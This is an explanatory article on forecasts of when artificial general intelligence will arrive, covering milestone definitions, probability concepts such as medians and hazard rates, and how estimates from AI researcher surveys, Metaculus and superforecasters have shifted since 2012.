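# When will artificial general intelligence arrive? How the forecasts have changed, and whether "I don't know" means 50 per cent

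## What is being forecast, and what does a probability of AGI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Several large AI companies say they aim to build it, and for more than a decade researchers, forecasters, company heads and members of the public have put dates or probabilities on its arrival. A person's *timeline* is the set of probabilities they give to the possible dates. Timelines vary widely. In a 2023 survey, some AI researchers expected machines to do every task better than people within a few years, and others expected it to take hundreds of years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

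Much of that spread is real disagreement about the future. Some of it arises because people use similar names for different events, or reduce a wide range of possible dates to a single year.

### Four milestones

| Milestone | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | A system matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work | Which work, which people, and whether physical skills count |
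| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether anyone uses them to do it |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every occupation completely | When employers would let them |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | What kind of system does it |

AGI is the loosest of the four, so a forecast of it means little until the forecaster fixes a threshold. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of AI tests, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.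 A machine that did most paid work, but needed a thousand times more practice than a person to learn each job, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. The forecasting site Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict in one way but too lax in another, because a system could satisfy all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

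HLMI comes from surveys of AI researchers, and its wording has changed. An early version referred to machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND). The later surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues set a much higher bar, requiring machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than humans.

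Full automation of labour concerns occupations rather than tasks. Researchers date it decades later than the task-based milestone, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two might be expected to arrive at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the milestone is defined by what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them.

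Transformative AI is defined by its consequences rather than by comparison with human abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often make this measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets a somewhat different threshold, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

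Sarma and colleagues divide the sequence behind these definitions into three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Then people put it into wide use. Finally, the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between stages can be long or short. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but software spreads over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

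### Whether AGI already exists

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Four academics made the most developed case for this in *Nature* in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition, a system able to do nearly every cognitive task a human can, and drops requirements that nobody imposes on individual people. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of working, or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, of the kind Alan Turing's imitation game tests; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve.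 They argue that current language models meet the first two, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

Chen and colleagues concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Philosophers commenting on that site raised other objections. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without any intelligence, so how a system produces its output also matters. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted during the argument, because it starts from the tasks humans can do, but Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric when critics ask for a body and movement.

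Story's objection seems more important for forecasting, because the choice of which tasks count can move a date by years. By contrast, if a gigantic look-up table did every job better and more cheaply than a worker, HLMI would have arrived whether or not the table was intelligent.

The dispute intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that it had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Astra did perform impressively on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. ARC Prize measured a score of 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when the model could keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the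 next. In the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the puzzles, unlike the world, have fixed rules and goals. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

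The heads of the leading laboratories also disagree with one another. In October Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, still expected AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while those early models were general but not very good. On that view, the interesting forecasts are about how capable AGI becomes.

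Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. As hikers climb, they notice a faint haze, then visibility falls to ten metres, then nine, and nobody can say when they entered the cloud. At some point they are plainly inside, and later they are plainly above. The word "cloud" is useful for planning the route, but less useful at the edge. In his Forethought essay, Ord sets a higher bar for AGI than the *Nature* piece does, but agrees that it is already debatable whether we are inside the cloud. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar description from Brockman, who had expected one big moment but said AGI came in bits and pieces.

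Whether AGI has arrived, or when it will, depends on the threshold used to define it. None of the claims above means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, or that they could take over every occupation. Forecasters can still estimate when AI might reach those thresholds or the transformative one.

### Credence, bets and calibration

A forecast such as "25 per cent by 2030" expresses a *credence*, a degree of belief in a statement on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to interpret this number is as a betting price. Someone with a credence of 0.25 would consider 25 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI, under some agreed definition, arrives by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. She would buy the ticket at 20 cents and sell it at 30.

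With AGI, such a bet is partly hypothetical. Sarma and colleagues point out that long-range bets tie up the bettor's money until the question resolves, and that a market has to replace "AGI" with a narrower condition that a judge can check. A dollar might also be worth far more or far less to its owner after AGI than before, and nobody could ever collect on a bet that AGI will never arrive. The betting price is better understood as what a person would pay if these obstacles were absent. It still connects a stated probability to the choices a person would make. Somebody who says 25 per cent but would refuse the ticket at a cent probably does not believe her own forecast.

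A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events to which she gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. Testing this takes many forecasts. A single outcome can hardly show it, since rain on a day with a 30 per cent chance of rain doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The arrival of AGI is a single outcome, and no expert has a record of predicting it. Splitting the forecast into yearly statements ("by 2028", "by 2029") helps less than it might seem, because one event settles all of them and they tend to be right or wrong together.

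### One forecast, worked through

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster fixes a definition of AGI and gives it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50 per cent by 2036 and 80 per cent by 2080. She gives 10 per cent to its never arriving, which leaves 10 per cent for some time after 2080. The numbers are invented, and so is this way of filling in the years between:

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year (%) | Chance of having arrived by its end (%) | Hazard rate (%) |
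|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2028 | 6 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 2029 | 7 | 17 | 7.8 |
| 2030 | 8 | 25 | 9.6 |
| 2031 | 6 | 31 | 8.0 |
| 2032 | 5 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 2033 | 4 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 2034 | 4 | 44 | 6.7 |
| 2035 | 3 | 47 | 5.4 |
| 2036 | 3 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 2037–2080 | 30 in all | 80 | about 2 a year |
| After 2080 | 10 in all | approaches 90 | – |
| Never | 10 | – | – |

The third column shows the *cumulative distribution*, which is the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. It can only rise or stay level, and here it never passes 90 per cent. The *median year* is the year it reaches 50 per cent, which here is 2036.

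The most likely single year is 2030, six years before the median. These are compatible because every other year has a probability below 8 per cent, yet the forecaster still gives three-to-one odds that 2030 will end without AGI. Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030.

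The *hazard rate* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The forecaster gives an 8 per cent chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and an 83 per cent chance that it has not arrived before then, so the hazard rate for 2030 is 8/83, or 9.6 per cent. After that the rate mostly falls, averaging about 2 per cent a year between 2037 and 2080. In effect, the forecaster believes that if the current burst of progress has not produced AGI by the mid-2030s, the remaining obstacles are probably harder than they looked.

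An *80 per cent interval* conventionally runs from the year when the cumulative probability reaches 10 per cent to the year when it reaches 90 per cent. Kokotajlo's runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's, for transformative AI, runs from 3 to 100 years ahead, with a median of 2038. Our forecaster's starts in 2028 and, if her last 10 per cent thins out over an unlimited future, has no end, because her cumulative probability never reaches 90 per cent. She still puts 70 per cent of her probability between the end of 2028 and the end of 2080.

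She cannot give an average, or mean, date at all. Computing a mean involves multiplying each date by its probability and adding up the results, but "never" is not a date. Replacing "never" with a large number doesn't help, because the mean then depends on the number chosen. A thousand years from now would add 100 years to the average wait, while a million would add 100,000. She can give a mean for the cases in which AGI does arrive, but that answers a different question and leaves out the 10 per cent probability she gives to "never".

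Suppose a journalist asks her for a number, and she gives her median, "ten years away". A second forecaster, who is almost certain that AGI will come between 2035 and 2037, would give the same answer. Her answer leaves out the 10 per cent chance she gives to AGI within two years, and the 20 per cent chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2080. Ord makes the same complaint about summarising Kokotajlo's forecast as "4 years", which nearly everyone would take to mean three to five. He suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions.

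### Two separate questions

Everything so far describes people who have an estimate. Surveys, forecasting platforms and past predictions can show, at least in part, what those estimates are, how they have changed and how accurate they have been. What somebody without an estimate should believe is a separate question. 80,000 Hours concludes from its review that expert opinion can neither confirm nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon. A reader may accept that and still have no estimate of her own for 2036. She would need a reason to trust the experts' median before adopting it. If she instead answered "50 per cent, because I don't know", she would be assuming that ignorance can be expressed as a probability, which also needs a reason.

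## How have AI researchers' estimates changed since 2012?

Most claims about what "experts" expect from AI rest on a few surveys of people who publish AI research. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed authors at the main AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar population in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and also questioned some of the 2016 respondents again.

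The table gives estimated dates for HLMI, or for the closest equivalent each team asked about. The figures in brackets are the number of years from the survey to that date.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2022 (9) | 2040 (27) |
| AI Impacts, May–June 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 (9) | 2061 (45) |
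| Zhang and colleagues, September–October 2019 | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | – | 2060 (41) |
| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2029 (7) | 2060 (38) |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2027 (4) | 2047 (24) |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly changed, but the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. These two measures are easy to confuse. A researcher who answers "2060" in both years has kept the same date and has six fewer years to wait. If she answers "forty years away" both times, she has moved the date back by six years, though she may feel she has been consistent.

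### From 2012 to 2019

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take part in their survey: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences specifically about AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 among the AGI conference participants and 2050 among the most-cited authors, which is why people often quote the result as "2040 to 2050". The AGI group supplied more replies than any other. Across all respondents, the median was 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance.

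(Later teams asked about 90 per cent as well, but the curves they fitted to the answers are least trustworthy that far out. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the curves assume that the milestone arrives eventually, which some respondents may not believe.)

Three years later, the first AI Impacts survey produced a date about twenty years further off. Both the question and the respondents had changed, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had lost confidence. The survey defined HLMI much more strictly, and Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, whether or not they were interested in AGI.

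Other surveys show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI, the earliest from 1972. Most of the group estimates fell between 2035 and 2050, but those made since 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. The surveys defined human-level AI differently, which may also explain some of the shift.

The 2019 survey is the only one in the table that can show whether researchers changed their minds or the survey simply reached different researchers. Zhang's team first contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences and received 289 usable forecasts, which gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060. When the team re-analysed the 2016 answers with its own averaging method, the date was 2058, so researchers' estimates seemed to have barely changed.

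The team then wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016 these 49 people had, as a group, put the 50 per cent point at 2062. In 2019 they put it at 2076, so their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant and could be noise. Of the people who replied the second time, 14 per cent had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29 per cent of those who didn't reply. That difference might affect how early or late the group's dates are, but it can't explain why the same people gave later dates than before.

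The definitions used give another reason to take the panel result seriously. The 49 panel members got the 2016 definition again, but the newly contacted researchers got an easier milestone, in which machines need to do only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. The easier milestone should have an earlier date, but its estimate was 2060, compared with an earlier estimate of 2058 for the harder one. Researchers' estimates for the same milestone may therefore have moved later, as the panel's did. This argument assumes that respondents pay close attention to definitions, which is doubtful given how they answer questions about full automation of labour.

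The field's overall estimate could also have stayed the same while individual researchers' estimates changed. Those already in the field in 2016 could have grown more cautious while newcomers arrived with earlier dates. A survey that samples the latest conference authors would show no change in that case.

The 2019 respondents' forecast for HLMI was roughly the same as in 2016, but they gave AI a 50 per cent chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may have been the reason for the earlier bestseller date.

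### The drop between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next one ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. In the roughly fifteen months between them, the 50 per cent date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. The 10 per cent date moved from 2029 to 2027.

The forecast for full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. It had earlier moved in the opposite direction, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164. In all three surveys it falls more than sixty years after the forecast for HLMI, a gap that Grace and colleagues cannot explain. The team randomly assigned respondents to either the HLMI question or the full-automation question (1,714 and 774 people in 2023), so the gap does not show that any individual gave inconsistent answers.

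The 48-year shift is less dramatic as a proportion of the expected wait, which fell from 142 years to 93 for full automation and from 38 to 24 for HLMI, a little over a third in each case. A forecaster who expects everything to take a third less time will move distant dates by decades and near ones by a year or two.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked when AI would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each of 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. On average, the dates came forward by one year, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Researchers in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fourteen years sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had, yet of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey also covered, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. When researchers give a date for HLMI, they may be giving something closer to an overall impression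 of how the field is going, and they don't seem to be adding up dates for its parts.

Grace's team asked respondents whether their own area had advanced faster in the first or second half of their time in it. The share choosing the second half was 67 per cent in 2016, 56 per cent in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2023. It was highest in 2016, when the forecast date for HLMI was furthest away, so an impression that progress is speeding up doesn't seem to explain the move to earlier dates on its own.

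Nobody recontacted the 2022 respondents, so no panel like Zhang's covers the biggest shift in the series. The pool also widened from two publication venues to six, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The drop also shows up within a single version of the question. The team asked half the respondents for probabilities at given years and half for years at given probabilities, and the first method reliably produces later dates. In 2023, even the half asked the first way put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for the whole 2022 sample.

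Turnover may explain some of the thirteen-year shift, but the two surveys drew on people who had published only a year or so apart, and many of them must have been the same researchers. A shift that large in such a short time is hard to produce unless many people changed their minds.

### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It had 1,580 respondents, fewer than in 2023 but over four times as many as in 2016. The headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the estimates seem to have kept moving earlier.

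Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the survey's median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the month the survey came out.

The 2023 results were public by January 2024, but the journal version followed 21 months later, in October 2025. Such a delay is not unusual in this literature. Zhang and colleagues collected most of their answers in the autumn of 2019 and released their paper in June 2022. The 2025 article's estimate of HLMI by 2047 therefore reflects what researchers thought in October 2023. That date had just moved thirteen years in fifteen months, so there is no good reason to assume it has stayed the same since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters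 Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent expert answers, from April and May 2026, but its panel is a different group of people answering different questions.

### How far researchers differ from one another

The AI Impacts team produces the dates in its series by fitting a smooth curve through each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves, so none of the dates is the view of a typical researcher. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement.

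The 10 per cent chance by 2027 is an average, so it doesn't show how much the researchers agreed. Nearly all of them could have put the chance at about 10 per cent. The average would have been the same if a tenth of them had been certain that HLMI would arrive by then and the rest had ruled it out, in which case one of the two groups would be badly wrong.

The actual answers lie between these extremes. Grace and colleagues plot a random selection of individual curves behind the average, and these cover a very wide range. The band of statistical uncertainty around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because they asked more people, and so knew the average more precisely. They warn that opinion had not begun to converge.

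In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2016 the Asian-educated group expected it in 30 years and the North American-educated group in 74. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that the Asian-educated group's expected wait was 49 per cent shorter. It is hard to think of technical evidence about AI that would be available to only one of the groups. So either they read the question differently, or their forecasts depend largely on their general outlook on technology.

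Researchers also disagree about what would happen after HLMI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those asked, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly right, 24 per cent thought the chances about even, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

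Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found some of this disagreement between academics and people at the leading AI labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and some from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the divide is in the field as a whole, but the divide means that a survey's result may depend on how many people from each side answer.

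### Who answers

About 85 per cent of the researchers with working email addresses did not answer the 2023 survey. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argues that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the risks of AI, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey but would have answered it differently.

Grace's team collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92 per cent. After a pilot comparing about a thousand people who were offered payment with about a thousand who weren't, the team offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people quit when the questions turned to human extinction.

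A response rate of 15 per cent is also less worrying than it sounds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26 per cent but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was around 10 per cent.

These precautions limit the problem but do not remove it. Several of the team's most reassuring checks also concern the answers about risk, not the dates. For instance, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5 per cent. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce that figure, but people who think HLMI is centuries away may still have been less likely to respond to the survey.

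Grace knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10 per cent of non-respondents, a figure she considers too high. If it were right, they would be about 8.5 per cent of the population. If they all gave HLMI no chance of arriving by 2047, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the average probability for 2047 would fall from 50 per cent to about 46. The date for a 50 per cent chance would then be a little later, but still well before the previous survey's 2060.

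This calculation's assumption about everyone else is weak. Most people ignore surveys because they are busy, and busy researchers may differ from the rest. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. In 2019, the respondents also had less-cited work than the non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. If the lab researchers who told Field and colleagues that they took explosive growth seriously also expect HLMI sooner, missing them makes the surveys' dates too late. The one demographic bias that AI Impacts could connect directly to timelines also makes the dates later, because people with first degrees from Asia expect HLMI earlier but were only 84 per cent as likely as average to respond. AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would probably have found a somewhat earlier date.

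Non-response casts more doubt on the forecast dates than on the trend. If the same kinds of people ignore the invitation every time, the surveys could all be wrong by ten years in the same direction and the change between them would still be correct. For non-response alone to explain the 2023 drop, the mix of people willing to answer would have had to change sharply in little more than a year. The arrival of ChatGPT might conceivably have done that by making enthusiasts keener to respond. But the response rate fell slightly, from 17 per cent to 15, and the newly added venues gave much the same answers as the old ones. It seems more likely that researchers did bring their dates forward in 2023, even if the 2047 date deserves little trust.

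## How have forecasting platforms, superforecasters and the public changed their estimates?

AI researchers understand the technology but were not chosen for their skill at prediction. Superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments) and users of forecasting platforms have shown that skill, though mostly on questions about the near future. Both groups now expect AGI much sooner than they did a few years ago. The public's expectations have changed far less, at least on a measure that one research team repeated in 2025 and 2026.

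### Metaculus since 2020

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the entries into one community forecast that moves as people add or revise their numbers. Its main AGI question dates from August 2020, when Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce such a system. The wording, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a prediction market, requires "a single unified software system". Longterm Wiki lists the four things it has to do:

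- pass a very hard Turing test, which lasts two hours and uses text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or show equivalent robotic skill;
- score at least 75 per cent on every subject in MMLU, a broad set of academic exam questions, and 90 per cent on average;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the programming problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt.

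A companion question concerns a "weakly general" system. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, such a system must be able to do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the maths part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For both questions, a single system must do all the tasks and be able to explain itself.

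The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025, February 2033 around June 2026, and 8 November 2030 in the second half of 2026. Rose Hadshar's account of a 2022 tournament, co-written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for October 2022. The bracketed dates in the table mark the middle half of the community's probability, with a quarter before the earlier date and a quarter after the later one.

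| When | General system | Weakly general system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | 2050 | 80,000 Hours; The Decoder |
| Earlier in 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | August 2027 (March 2026 – March 2031) | Barnett |
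| February 2026 | 2033 | – | 80,000 Hours |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | Metaculus |

The Metaculus date for the general system moved about 26 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and roughly two-thirds of that change happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed that summer had barely changed their dates since 2016. One team in the 2022 tournament noticed that the Metaculus date had moved 15 years earlier within months, and linked the change to several new models, including the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The researchers could have seen the same models, so Metaculus users either reacted to them faster or gave them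 more weight.

In the year to February 2026, the forecast dates for a 25 and a 50 per cent chance of AGI each slipped by two years, according to 80,000 Hours. The median slipped by closer to three years when measured from the early-2025 figure in the table, so the size of the reversal depends on the starting week.

The passing of time alone, without any bad news about AI, could explain perhaps half of this slippage. In early 2025 the community put a 25 per cent chance on AGI arriving by October 2026. Suppose that 10 of those 25 points fell before February 2026. A forecaster who learned only that AGI had not arrived by then would remove those 10 points and find the midpoint of the remaining 90. Her new median would be the date by which she had originally given AGI a 55 per cent chance of arriving (the 10 points removed plus half of the remaining 90). If she had spread her probability evenly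 between April 2030 (50 per cent) and April 2038 (75 per cent), that date would be in late 2031.

By the second half of 2026 the median was back within a year of where it had been in early 2025, and the middle half of the distribution spanned eight and a half years, down from about twelve in June. It's unclear whether these changes came before or after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the release may not be the cause.

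In 2023 the community expected the weakly general system by January 2026. That month passed, and the median is now September 2027. One possible reason is slow progress. Another is that no company has much reason to make a single product do this particular set of things. A team in the 2022 tournament made the same objection to a similar question, suggesting that winning at *Montezuma's Revenge* might not be anyone's top priority.

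Metaculus users also expect 28 months to pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, their date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median for the general system. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the general system. Predicting superintelligence first would still make sense if many forecasters expect the general system's robotics condition to take longest.

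The people answering have changed too. The number who had forecast the weakly general system rose from about 20 at the start to 747 by 2023, and the number forecasting the general system rose from 1,499 in early 2025 to about 1,900. 80,000 Hours suspects that these forecasters are unusually interested in AI. As with the surveys of researchers, newcomers could have moved the median without anyone changing their mind.

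### What superforecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, provides the main evidence on superforecasters who were not chosen for an interest in AI. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October.

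The superforecasters' median forecast was a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2012–13 survey of AI researchers, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Relying on his judgement avoids having to define AGI, but forecasters then have to predict what he will say as well as how the technology will develop.

Hadshar compares these forecasts with those of Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an exceptional record who had studied AI much more closely. The figures are percentages.

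| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: Bostrom affirms AGI | 1 | 20.5 | 74.8 |
| All experts: Bostrom affirms AGI | 3 | 45.5 | 85 |
| AI experts (five people): Bostrom affirms AGI | 9 | 46 | 87 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023: AI passes a hard Turing test | 31 | 63 | 81 |

Samotsvety's probability of AGI by 2030 was 31 times the tournament superforecasters'. Its probability for 2050 was three times theirs, and for 2100 the two were almost the same. Both groups thought AGI would probably come this century, but they disagreed about when.

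They were also forecasting different events. Samotsvety forecast when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5 per cent who could consult experts. That test is demanding, but it doesn't depend on Bostrom's opinion. Samotsvety also gave its numbers nearly two months after ChatGPT came out. 80,000 Hours puts the 2030 figure at about 28 per cent and notes that the team had expected AGI considerably later when it forecast in 2022. It's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the wording, ChatGPT, or Samotsvety's greater interest in AI.

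ChatGPT alone probably didn't change the other superforecasters' minds. In the institute's follow-up survey of participants, held between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070. That was lower than the 20.5 per cent chance the tournament's superforecasters had given that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The follow-up defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree. More than twice as many superforecasters answered it as answered the Bostrom question.

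Other answers in the follow-up are harder to defend. The follow-up defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rose more than 15 per cent above its previous peak, and the superforecasters gave that a 3.8 per cent chance by 2070. When asked simply whether output would grow that fast by 2100, they said 3 per cent. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because it includes every case in which the growth happens by 2070. The experts were more inconsistent, giving 16 per cent by 2070 and 10 per cent by 2100. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made respondents think about AI, while the question about growth made them think about economic history. Participants also had no incentives in this survey and didn't discuss their answers, which may have made them less careful.

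The tournament also asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. Its definition leaves out Metaculus's robot requirement and adds learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play, though 80,000 Hours describes the two definitions as the same. The target should be easier without the robot, yet the superforecasters' median was 2060, when Metaculus's forecast for its general system was 2040. The experts' median was 2046. One team knew that Metaculus had an earlier date for a harder target, and thought its users were underestimating how hard it would be for a single AI system to do such different tasks.

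### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

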